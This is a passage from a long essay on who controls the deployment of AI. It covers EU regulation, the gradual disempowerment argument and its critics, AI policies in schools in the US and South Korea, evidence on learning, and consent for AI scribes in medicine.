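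A private hospital that installs its ranking system in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply if it waited until January. This gives it a reason to buy early, which is how entrenchment starts. The exemption may be short-lived for software that suppliers keep redesigning, depending on what regulators and courts accept as a significant change.

### Whether deciding together restores control

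A collective decision gives control to a group, but not necessarily to each member. A law forbidding insurers from requiring hospitals to use ranking software would give the hospitals some control over deployment, because their managers could refuse it. University leaders also decide on behalf of a group when they require every student to use AI, but their decision leaves the students with less control than before. It matters who took part in the decision, whether they could have decided otherwise, and whether they can still change their minds.

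Even a fair vote to ban an AI tool binds people who want to use it. Suppose 60 parents would each gain one unit of welfare from a ban on AI homework help, and 40 would each lose three. The ban passes by majority vote, and the parents as a group are 60 units worse off.

Without a rule, families who use AI put those who would rather not use it at a disadvantage. Some people want the tool only because others have it, and would lose little if nobody had it. People who want it for other reasons have a real complaint against a ban, which a narrower rule can often meet. A school could ban AI from graded essays but let a blind pupil use it to read. Similarly, the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images exempts images made with the person's explicit consent and some medical uses.

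A more practical worry is that officials don't know enough to decide well. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules largely because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to check compliance.

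Some decisions need little technical knowledge. Legislators don't have to understand how software infers emotions to decide that employers shouldn't use it on their staff. Where technical facts do matter, a decision not made by a national regulator often falls to a hospital committee with an hour to spare and the supplier's own figures, and it is hard to see why that committee would know more than the regulator. Officials can also decide provisionally. A mistaken two-year moratorium expires, although patients who would have benefited in the meantime still lose.

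Suppliers may also shape the rules in their own favour. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies have an incentive to resist some regulation to protect future profits, and that the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. The EU's 2026 changes were partly what companies would want. Besides the delay, employers and suppliers now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

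Late standards are a genuine reason for delay, so the postponement does not prove regulatory capture. The legislators also resisted a looser arrangement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Commission wanted the start date to depend on when it decided the standards were ready, up to a final deadline. The Council and the Parliament both insisted on fixed dates. They also added bans while postponing the more complicated duties. A plain ban is perhaps harder to weaken than a duty whose meaning depends on technical standards, though one law is weak evidence for this. If legislatures left the matter alone, suppliers would instead use their influence on hospitals and school districts one by one, with fewer people watching.

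The remaining objection is that a place that abstains from using AI may lose out to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on AI, but they warn that if some countries give up its economic benefits to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

How much a place loses by restricting AI depends on which uses it restricts. A country that kept AI out of its export industries could become poorer, but one that stops employers from using AI to read their workers' faces probably loses very little. A country or bloc with a large market can also reduce the disadvantage to its own companies by holding foreign sellers to the same rules. The AI Act applies to suppliers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so an American company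 can't undercut a European one there by ignoring the Act, though this doesn't protect European companies competing in America.

### Gradual disempowerment

All these instruments depend on governments and employers having some reason to pay attention to people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could gradually remove much of that reason, even without a sudden leap in ability or an AI system trying to seize power.

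The argument starts from two ways in which people keep large institutions working roughly in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or taking their business elsewhere. The other is the influence they have simply because the institutions can't function without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

People matter to the economy as workers and as customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and so would people's spending unless they had other income. Strikes would lose their force because employers could use AI instead. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions might lose to faster ones that didn't. Some of this change could happen before AI can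 do the work, because people are less likely to train for jobs they expect a machine to take over.

States have needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff their offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped persuade governments to educate their populations and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The same could happen in a state that taxed AI companies instead of workers. If AI also did the work of police and soldiers, it would remove another restraint on the state, because human forces sometimes refuse orders.

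Culture has been loosely restrained by its dependence on people. They can hold beliefs that harm them, but a way of life that ruins everyone who follows it tends to die out with its followers. Ideas that AI systems produced and spread would not depend on healthy human followers in the same way. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might not notice a harmful change in their culture, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. They would then not object through elections, boycotts or public consultations. This is possible but difficult to test, since people who were getting what they wanted would not object either.

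Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of the three to correct another puts more of the burden on the first. If a democratic state taxed AI and shared out the money, for instance, people who used to support the state with their taxes would depend on it for their income, just as it came to need them less. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide little. In the worst, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put these to more profitable use. The paper proposes measuring human influence, limiting AI's autonomy in certain fields, taxing the revenue it generates and making democratic processes faster, but concedes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

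### Criticisms of the argument

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would still control the economy after wages were lost, because the income would go to the owners of the AI systems and data centres. Those owners could use AI to invest it, and they would still decide what was worth producing. A few people would therefore probably gain great power, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't reliably pursue what their users want. With trustworthy AI advisers, the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would foresee losing power themselves, and there are few enough of them to coordinate.

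One reply is that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. Property also lasts only as long as a state protects it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't if nobody needs her work. The owners' position is less secure for these reasons. But kings mostly lost their power through open and often violent struggle, so their example hardly shows that people could lose control without noticing.

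The disagreement matters less than it seems for collective decisions about deployment. If power passed to a few hundred owners and officials, most people would have as little say over their schools and hospitals as if it had passed to machines.

The notes also question whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a system that understood their interests better might give them more of what they want. Even so, a transplant patient, for example, may care who chose between two defensible ways of allocating organs, as well as whether the choice was competent.

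Jedlička criticises the argument as a form of technological determinism. It describes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that could slow the process, such as strikes, protests and new political parties. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies into people who depend on its growth and people who lose from it. The process also seems unlikely to unfold the same way everywhere, because the EU has a tradition of protecting workers and China's ruling party keeps tight control of the economy.

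This is a fair complaint, since the paper says little about organised resistance. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could add that the machine-breakers lived in a society that still needed labour, whereas AI might let a government do without its protesters and help it stop them from organising.

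The most practical disagreement is about timing. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests dealing with the problems as they emerge, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. *Position* (2026) argues for passing a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after their citizens. Its comparison with oil states is a better argument for acting early than for despair. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, probably in part because it already had strong democratic institutions.

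Waiting for clear evidence of harm is reasonable only if people will still have some leverage once they have it. Nurses who object to a ranking system can threaten to strike while the hospital needs them to run the emergency department. If they wait until the hospital can manage without them, they may have much better evidence against the system but no way to make the managers act on it.

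## Control over AI in schools

Pupils have the least power to refuse the AI in their schools, although they are the ones who use it. The law makes most of them attend, and adults choose the software. Only a parent, a teacher, a principal, a district or a state can refuse for them. In the United States, people at several of these levels have recently tried to do so.

### Who can say no

In *AI is the Latest Threat to Parental Rights in Education*, Jones, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University, describes trying to opt her children out of school technology. The online registration form had a box to tick if she wanted them to use school devices and the school network, and she left it blank. Administrators later told her that parents could not opt out because technology was part of the district's "blended learning curriculum" and teachers could not run a class in two different ways.

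A 1998 American law requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect data from children under 13. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has advised that schools can consent on parents' behalf. A company that uses the data only for the school's educational purposes may presume that the school has the parents' permission. Jones wants the commission to withdraw this advice, and wants schools to get parents' informed consent before pupils use AI. The administrators' concern about teaching is reasonable, though. If one child in a class of 25 can't use the reading program, the teacher has to prepare a second lesson or give up the program for everybody.

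In July 2026 the Florida Department of Education was considering a draft rule that would require schools to tell parents which AI teaching tools they had approved, for which grades and subjects, and how pupils would use them (The Capitolist, *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools*, 2026). Parents could opt their child in or out, limit the child's time on a tool, and read the child's exchanges with it. Those who opted out would get information about alternatives without AI. If the department adopted the rule, districts would have to comply by January.

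The draft provides for notice and an alternative, both of which an effective opt-out needs, but telling parents about an alternative doesn't ensure that it is good. The draft also leaves each family to decide alone, like the parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment. A mother who would rather no child used AI for essays could opt her son out, but his teacher would still compare his essays with those of classmates who used it.

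New Mexico has required public schools to use Amira, a program that listens to children read aloud and catches their mistakes, from kindergarten to second grade since the start of the 2025–26 school year. Robbins (2026) reports in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* that two districts, Santa Fe and Los Alamos, paused it in the summer of 2026. Parents feared that the company was keeping recordings of their children's voices to train commercial software, and the Los Alamos superintendent wrote that she could not tell families where the recordings were or who had access to them. Los Alamos went back to a reading test that a teacher gives in person. Unless the state issued guidance by mid-August, Santa Fe planned to use a program that does not record voices. Both districts could pause Amira because they still had another way to test reading.

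Albuquerque, the state's largest district, kept using Amira, while in Los Alamos teachers would give the test. By the end of May, 34% of Albuquerque's first graders and 39% of its second graders were proficient in reading, the district's best results since at least 2021. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this was due to the software. Sally DeRadke, whose child was about to enter second grade in Albuquerque, told the reporter that she wanted her child tested, but not by an AI tool, and hoped the district would create an opt-out.

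A state can also forbid a use of AI. Utah passed a law in 2026 that bans schools from using AI to grade pupils' work or to make high-stakes decisions about their learning, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

### AI that arrives in an update

New Mexico's schools used a testing program called Istation until Amira Learning bought the company behind it. The state then began using Amira. Robbins reports that a legislative analyst told a committee in May 2026 that it was unclear how the state had vetted the software or whom it had consulted.

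Schools can also acquire AI without changing supplier. In August 2026 Google opened the Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom to pupils of all ages, having previously limited it to students aged 18 or over. Google says more than 150 million students and teachers use Classroom. A Gemini tab now let pupils turn course materials into flashcards, get help with maths and writing assignments, and generate images. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, describes how districts had to decide almost at once whether to block it, without the vetting they normally do before pupils get new software. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story. His school kept Gemini off because there had been no staff-wide training in it.

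Google defended the move by saying it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. The tab appeared only in districts that had already given pupils access to Gemini in another form, so Google did not override any district that had switched it off. But by allowing one Gemini app, a district had not agreed to put a chatbot beside every assignment. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney calls this defaulting to "adoption, rather than permission". Torney works for the Youth AI Safety Institute, which had rated the school version of Gemini a high risk in January, partly because it missed signs of psychosis and treated a sixth grader much like a high school senior.

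Chatbots don't have to be switched on by default. Jiang reports that Microsoft's Copilot is off for school pupils until an administrator turns it on, and that children under 13 cannot use it. Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot and limits its classroom product to teachers. If an administrator has to turn the AI on, the district has at least made a decision, though perhaps a hasty one, which it has not done if it finds AI in its software after an update.

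Some colleges have insisted on deciding for themselves whether to turn on AI features. In February 2026 Google began enabling Gemini inside the word processor and spreadsheet that Middlebury College in Vermont uses. Google had supplied a switch, so the college could turn Gemini off again, and Smith (2026) told staff and students that it had done so while the campus discussed what to do.

Schools often can't cleanly separate the AI in a program from the rest of it. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee of Stanford University points out that generative AI now helps lay out slides in PowerPoint, translates for pupils who are learning English, reads text aloud and can even supply the predictive text in an email. Lee thinks that districts that "ban" generative AI probably mean to turn off chatbots and tools that write a pupil's essay or solve a maths problem. If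 so, they would do better to write the rule that way, because a teacher can tell whether a program writes essays but usually can't tell what kind of model suggested the next word.

Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein that it was "a lazy argument" to say that AI is in everything, so nobody should try to ban it. Clancy also thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. That is more plausible when the restrictions come from a district with hundreds of thousands of pupils than when they come from one school in Ohio.

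### New York City and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States both restricted pupils' use of AI on 2 September 2026. The table draws on accounts by Klein and by Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils affected | Nearly 600,000, from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade | About 378,000, in every grade |
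| What it stops | AI learning tools for these pupils, and "companion" chatbots for all pupils | Generative AI on devices the district owns |
| What it leaves alone | Some AI for special education pupils and English learners; limited use in high schools; teachers' own use | Pupils' own phones and computers |
| Who announced it | The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels | District officials, at a meeting of the district's AI committee |
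| How long it lasts | The 2026–27 school year | The 2026–27 school year |

New York also had to deal with AI inside products its schools already used. Officials said they would turn off the generative AI in about 38 of these products and drop any whose AI they could not disconnect. One of the products affected was Amira, which New Mexico required schools to use. High school pupils in New York can use five approved AI programmes, in no more than five classes per school and only for limited periods or assignments.

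Both districts had reversed their AI policies before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it the following month, but within a year New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). In March 2026 New York proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected so strongly that the chancellor shelved the draft, admitting it had "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer.

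New York's reversal therefore owes much to organised parents and teachers, and to the election of a new mayor. A coalition there had campaigned for a full moratorium and welcomed the partial one, though it objected to the high school pilots and the lack of measures for judging the tools. Others objected to how the policy was made. Keri Rodrigues, who leads the National Parents Union, complained to Klein that officials had promised parents a say and then presented them with a finished policy.

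The same complaint applies at least as well to Los Angeles. Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the moratorium surprised both parents and the school board. Campaigners who had come to the meeting to ask for restrictions had to rewrite their speeches as they gave them. They got what they wanted, but an equally sudden reversal could give supporters of AI what they want. In November the district announced that it would survey parents, pupils and staff before settling its longer-term policy, Yu (2026) reports in *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*. The moratorium lasts only a year, so the answers could still affect what replaces it.

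Google has since made such restrictions harder to keep. Its search engine puts an AI summary above the results by default, and according to Torney, nobody, not even an administrator, could turn this off in August. Los Angeles had told pupils not to interact with the summaries, but they could hardly avoid seeing them. In early November Google announced that from January it would stop providing Search to schools that rejected its AI. Ross (2026) explains in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that Search and several AI services will be off for school accounts until an administrator enables them, but that a school may not be able to have Search without the AI inside it.

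*Google Introduces Big Change For Students* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google presents the change as giving schools greater control. In one respect it does, because pupils will get these services only if someone at the district turns them on. Torney complained in August about the lack of this permission. But the district has to accept or refuse Search and its AI together. Mayor Mamdani and other critics accused Google of trying to pressure schools into using AI, according to *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (CBS News, 2026). *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement.

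How much pressure this puts on districts depends on their alternatives. Ross notes that other search tools exist, though districts would have to check their AI features, their privacy practices and whether they work with school systems. By Olsaretti's test, most districts probably still have an acceptable alternative. They would have much less choice if Google attached the same condition to Classroom or to the inexpensive laptops that run on its software, because refusing would mean replacing devices, retraining teachers and moving years of coursework.

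### South Korea's AI textbooks

In 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced digital textbooks that would use AI to adjust exercises to each pupil. It planned to require them in maths, English and computing from March 2025, beginning with four year groups. More than 50,000 people signed a petition asking parliament to delay the programme. Parliament voted to take away the books' status as official textbooks, but the acting president vetoed the bill in January 2025. The ministry made the books voluntary for the first year.

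Roughly a third of schools signed up for the books. The share ranged from nearly every school in Daegu to fewer than one in ten in Sejong, which suggests that regional education offices influenced adoption more than the books' merits did. Teachers and pupils complained of technical faults and extra work, and some parents worried about data and screen time. By the second semester, the number of schools using the books had fallen from about 4,100 to about 2,100.

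In June 2025 South Koreans elected a new president, Lee Jae-myung, who had promised to end the books' official status. In August, five months after the launch, parliament reclassified them as supplementary material. Schools could still use them, but no longer had to treat them as textbooks and could not count on the same public funding. By then the government had spent around 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million) on the programme, and publishers had invested roughly another 800 billion won. The publishers threatened legal action. The tablets and networks that schools had acquired for the programme remained useful for other things.

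The reversal was expensive but did little harm to lessons, because paper textbooks were available and teachers still knew how to teach from them after one semester. The voluntary year also helped, because it let schools leave before parliament decided and gave parliament figures on how many had left. If the ministry had kept to its original plan, every school would have been using the AI textbooks, and the fall in demand would have been much harder to see.

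It also mattered that the AI was in a separate product, whose legal status parliament could remove by amending a law. To remove the AI inside a search engine, South Korea's parliament or New York's mayor would have to either lose the search engine or make Google supply a version without AI.

### What AI does to learning

The case for refusing AI in schools would be much weaker if AI reliably helped children learn. The best-known evidence that it may not comes from a 2023 experiment in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school pupils different kinds of help with maths practice. One group used ordinary GPT-4, then a leading model. Another used a version that gave hints designed by teachers rather than simply giving the answer, and a third had only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and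 those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, the pupils who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The guided tutor largely removed this harm, but its users did no better than pupils who had practised without AI.

Pupils asked for answers, got them and missed the practice, and this problem remains even though the model is long out of date. A better model might give clearer explanations to pupils who want them, but it would also give more reliable answers to those who don't want an explanation. Companies have since added guided modes to their chatbots, but these help only if pupils stay in them. Torney reports that pupils could easily switch out of Gemini's guided mode, and that it would write a full essay when asked. The AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments that testers gave them.

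A more recent experiment had more favorable results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let about half the students use AI and barred the rest from using it. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took a second test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

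Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about three-quarters of the original gain. The students with AI had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which may be why they learned more.

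Both tests were short, however. The average gain was about a third of a question on the first test, which had five questions, and about half a question on the second, which had ten. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, published in March, Contractor and Reyes estimated that about 110% of the gain lasted, so the figure of three-quarters is not very precise. Students who had been allowed AI also broke the rules more often during the first test, although Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of those students' advantage.

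The way students used AI seems to have mattered. About half of those who used it mostly asked it to explain things, and about a third mostly had it do the work. The first group kept its gains on the tests, and its later essays tended to be better. The second group wrote better essays while it had AI but lost the improvement without it. Students chose how to use AI, so some of this difference may reflect the kind of student who asks for explanations, but it fits the Turkish result.

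Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The effect for the Turkish pupils who used ordinary GPT-4 was −0.19. Teacher-guided practice, including after-school English classes in Nigeria, produced gains of 0.21 to 0.26, and a tutor based on the course's own textbook produced a gain of 0.34. In a 2026 experiment, software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it.

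So the evidence favours some uses of AI in teaching over others, and gives little support to either giving every pupil a chatbot or banning AI entirely. It is less informative about young children, because the Middlebury students were about 20 years old, had high test scores and mostly used AI already. Unlike an eight-year-old, a 20-year-old who lets AI draft an essay has usually learned to write. New York therefore has some reason to treat its younger pupils differently from those in high school, although experiments on older students can't establish that AI harms younger ones. Experiments lasting a week or a term also can't show how years of use would affect either group.

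Contractor and Reyes warned in March that even if AI helped with a task like the one in their study, wide adoption could still reduce learning overall, because students might use it elsewhere mainly to avoid work. A district can check for this by giving students a test without AI some weeks after a pilot and comparing their results with those of similar students who did not take part. Without such a comparison, New York's high school pilots will show whether students and teachers liked the tools but not whether anyone learned more.

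### Refusal and unequal access

In *Refusing Educational Technology*, Shah, Stroupe and colleagues argue that most critics of AI in schools concede too much by asking for safeguards. They call this view "critical optimism", the belief that AI can do serious harm but that schools can put it to good use with the right guardrails. For example, they question the purpose of the warning in a university syllabus that tells students that AI models invent facts, are prone to extreme bias and depend on stolen labour, and then encourages students to use them because their assignments may be better and take less time.

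They propose instead to begin with caution and be ready to refuse, which means keeping a technology out of a place where people can reasonably expect it to do more harm than good. Teachers can practise what Shah and colleagues call curricular refusal by presenting not using AI as a legitimate choice and having pupils examine why companies want it in schools. Bureaucratic refusal means side-stepping an order from above. When one teacher's district required her to attend training sponsored by an AI company, she joined other teachers and some researchers in investigating whether the product solved any problem they had. Superintendents and school boards can practise administrative refusal by running a small pilot before signing a long contract, or by demanding independent research before they buy.

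Much of this is milder than the word "refusal" suggests. The teacher investigated the product, and a pilot is a way of deciding whether to adopt it. Many critical optimists would approve of both. Shah and colleagues differ mainly in where they put the burden of proof. They think a school should go without the technology until someone produces good evidence for it, as medicine requires for a new drug. This is roughly the condition that the hospital with the demanding insurer could not meet, and it seems a sensible rule for a product that a district would use on every child. But the rule depends on pilots, because a district that refused those too would never get the evidence.

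Their use of history is less convincing. Schools have bought one technology after another, from silent films to online courses, and most delivered little of what was promised. That is a good reason to doubt sellers' claims, but a technology that had little effect did not necessarily do harm. Shah and colleagues also cite studies of actual harm, such as software that monitors pupils and brings more of them into contact with the police. On learning, they say that research offers no consistent evidence of benefit from generative AI. That is still fair, since results range from losses to substantial gains. But general wariness understates the evidence that now supports some kinds of tutoring.

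They admit that teachers who refuse can be reprimanded or lose their jobs, and that refusing AI altogether would not be practical or even desirable for everyone. The harm that has received most attention, however, is to pupils. Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher and principal who now runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that children of middle- and upper-income parents would learn to use AI anyway, and that "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer".

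There is some evidence of such a gap. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* reports that in 2025 AI use was 24 percentage points higher among teenagers from high-income families than among those from low-income families, twice the gap of the year before. Schools in poor areas are also less prepared to close it. By autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers in generative AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts.

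However, a gap in use is not necessarily a gap in skill. If better-off teenagers are mostly having AI write their essays, poorer ones may be learning more. Bringing AI into school might not narrow the gap either. At Middlebury, students with higher grades and test scores tended to gain more from AI, so giving everyone the same chatbot could leave weaker pupils further behind. Bellwether also raises the possibility that pupils in some places will get cheap automated tools instead of teachers and other human support. A ban on AI would protect them from that, but would also deprive them of good tutoring.

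Brizard's objection is strongest for pupils who are close to leaving school or have nobody at home to help them, and weaker for small children. A child who starts using AI at fourteen rather than at ten loses four years of practice, but with products that will have changed completely by the time she looks for a job. New York's rule partly reflects this, since it allows some AI in high schools and makes exceptions for pupils who need it to follow lessons. The objection applies more strongly to Los Angeles, which stopped AI for seventeen-year-olds too. A district could also teach pupils how AI works and where it fails without having it tutor them, although they would probably learn this better with some supervised use.

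### What parents want

In a February 2026 survey of 1,511 parents of children in American public schools, 79% wanted a voice in how schools use AI, but only 30% said anyone had asked for their input (National Parents Union, 2026). Only 37% said their child's school had shared any information about an AI policy, and about two-thirds wanted stronger protection for their children's data. The National Parents Union campaigns for parents to have more influence, so it has an interest in this result, but Bellwether also cites a finding that 57% of parents said nobody had asked them for feedback on AI tools in schools.

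Parents who want a say in how schools use AI do not necessarily want to ban it, and their views differ. In a January 2026 survey that Bellwether cites, women viewed AI negatively on balance and men viewed it positively, while Black respondents were among the most favourable groups. People Bellwether interviewed thought the backlash against classroom technology came disproportionately from better-off, more educated parents. The head of a parents' organisation in Washington, D.C., said that many Black and lower-income families there were still trying to get a reliable laptop and an internet connection, and that the "no screens" conversation felt remote to them.

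This is a problem for districts that rely on meetings to learn what parents want. The parents who spoke in Los Angeles had time to attend and an organisation behind them. A survey can reach more families, but it has to ask about specific uses of AI, because a parent who likes software that translates the school's letters may hate a chatbot that her son treats as a friend. A school district in Anaheim, California, has had families, teachers and pupils sort particular uses into red, yellow and green. They split between red and green on using AI to explain a medical test result. Some valued the help for people without easy access to a doctor, and others worried about privacy. They then discussed asking a chatbot about the result but leaving out anything that identified the patient.

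## Control over AI in health care

It can be harder for a hospital to drop a medical technology than for a school to drop an AI tutor, because the school can usually go back to textbooks. The hospital's staff may have forgotten the older method, or a court may expect them to use the newer one.

### The technological imperative

Critics of medicine have long complained of a "technological imperative", the idea that what doctors can do becomes what they must do. In the 1960s, the American economist Victor Fuchs used a similar phrase for doctors' desire to do everything they were trained to do, regardless of the costs and benefits.

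Around 1970, for example, hospitals began buying machines that continuously record a baby's heartbeat during labour. No randomised trial had yet compared them with a midwife or nurse listening at intervals. Trials later found that continuous monitoring led to fewer seizures in newborns but more caesareans, and did not clearly reduce deaths or cerebral palsy. By then the practice was routine in American hospitals. One nurse could watch several screens at once, and obstetricians worried about having no printed trace to show a court.

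In *Is There a Technological Imperative in Health Care?* (2002), the Norwegian philosopher Bjørn Hofmann took technology's influence on doctors seriously but denied that it relieves anyone of responsibility. People decided to buy the monitors, staff the wards around them and treat a missing trace as suspicious, and we can ask those people for their reasons.

That doesn't mean any particular doctor has control. A junior obstetrician is responsible for how she reads a trace, but she can't decide whether the ward uses the monitors. The medical director whose insurer required the ranking system was in a similar position. Hospital managers, insurers and professional bodies have more power over what becomes routine, so they bear more responsibility for it.

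### AI scribes become routine

AI scribes are at an earlier stage than the monitors. A scribe records the consultation on a phone or computer, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft a clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to check.

Estimates of how many doctors use AI scribes depend on the question asked. In a poll of Australian general practitioners (GPs), the share who said they were using scribes in their practice rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025 (Wisbey, 2025, *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year*). But a GP could truthfully say yes if only a colleague used one. *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports a survey of 1,535 GPs in which only 18.7% said they personally used a scribe for consultations. That was still probably more than double the share a year and a half earlier.

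In the United States, 28% of doctors used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes in early 2026, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 29% used scribes or similar voice tools in January, up from 20% the previous April. So most doctors in both countries were still writing their notes without a scribe. Those who start using one tend to continue, though, and more than a third of the Australian users had the scribe on in at least 80% of their consultations. In *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, Lewis (2026) already writes as though scribes will become compulsory.

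Scribes are also starting to do more than take notes. The Medical Republic reports that Heidi, one of the main suppliers in Australia, has added a function that analyses the consultation summary and makes recommendations. A clinic that agreed to a note-taking tool could therefore end up with one that gives diagnostic advice, much as schools found a chatbot in their classroom software.

Regulators disagree about when an AI scribe counts as a medical device. Australia treats a scribe as one if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment, but not if it only transcribes and summarises. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) requires any scribe that summarises to be registered as a medical device. Software that summarises may leave out something important.

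### Asking the patient

In the United States, the rules on recording a conversation vary by state. KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* explains that doctors commonly ask for permission aloud at the start of the visit, and that if a patient says no, the doctor will probably just go back to typing. A patient can also ask for a pause before discussing something sensitive. Where doctors ask permission and respect the answer, the opt-out is good because the patient knows about the AI scribe, still gets care and can change her mind.

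Australian privacy law requires consent to be informed and voluntary when a clinic collects health information, and in some parts of the country it may be a crime to record a private conversation without consent. Clinics seem to be less strict in practice. *Off the Record*, a report by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, looked for the privacy policies of 60 medical providers that appeared to use AI scribes. Only four policies mentioned the scribes, and 13 providers had no policy on their website. Many of the 60 came from suppliers' online customer lists, so they may not be typical, and a doctor can explain a scribe in person without mentioning it in a policy. But some of the explanations were also poor, including a waiting-room poster that told patients they consented by reading it.

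In another case, a father didn't realise that an AI scribe was running until his son's GP began saying things that didn't seem to be addressed to him. The case note he later received said that he had consented. A patient in California alleges something similar in a lawsuit against a large health system. If the draft note can include a statement that the patient agreed, the medical record is weak evidence that anyone asked the patient for consent.

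In May 2026 the Guardian reported that a Melbourne psychiatrist was refusing new patients unless they agreed to a scribe. On her registration form, she told patients who objected to ask their own doctor for a referral to someone else. The form gave clearer notice than the poster but offered no alternative within the practice. Digital Rights Watch also found a clinic whose online booking form patients could not complete without consenting.

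The group considers the psychiatrist's terms unlawful because consent given on those terms isn't voluntary. A court might disagree, because doctors in private practice choose many of their own working methods and a patient can look for another psychiatrist, as a patient who dislikes video appointments might. By Olsaretti's test, whether the consent is voluntary depends on whether the patient has an acceptable alternative. Someone with three other psychiatrists nearby who are taking patients has one, but someone who is seriously ill and faces a wait of several months probably doesn't.

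Patients may have good reasons to object to an AI scribe, especially in psychiatry. If they know that software is recording them, they may be reluctant to talk honestly about violence at home, drug use or sex. The scribe's notes could then lack this information, even if they record more of what was said.

Digital Rights Watch's *Petition* (July 2026) asks for a legal right to refuse AI scribes, "no questions asked" and without any loss of care. According to AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’*, the Consumers Health Forum of Australia has separately called for minimum standards on how GPs obtain and record consent. The forum's chief executive, Elizabeth Deveny, argues that a quick question at the start isn't enough, because patients may not want to spend their appointment asking about software.

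In a poll that Wisbey cites, 88% of GPs said most patients were happy for them to use an AI scribe. The true level of comfort could be lower, because patients may find it hard to say no to a doctor's face. But if refusals really are rare, giving patients the right to refuse would add little work for doctors, such as two sets of notes a day for a doctor who sees 25 patients.

### What doctors gain from scribes

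Mara Gordon, a family doctor in New Jersey, says in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) that her AI scribe saves her time, but that she values it more for letting her look at her patient instead of the screen. Other clinicians report less exhaustion. Wisbey describes a study of 186 clinicians in which the share reporting administrative burden fell from 52% to 39% after a month with a scribe.

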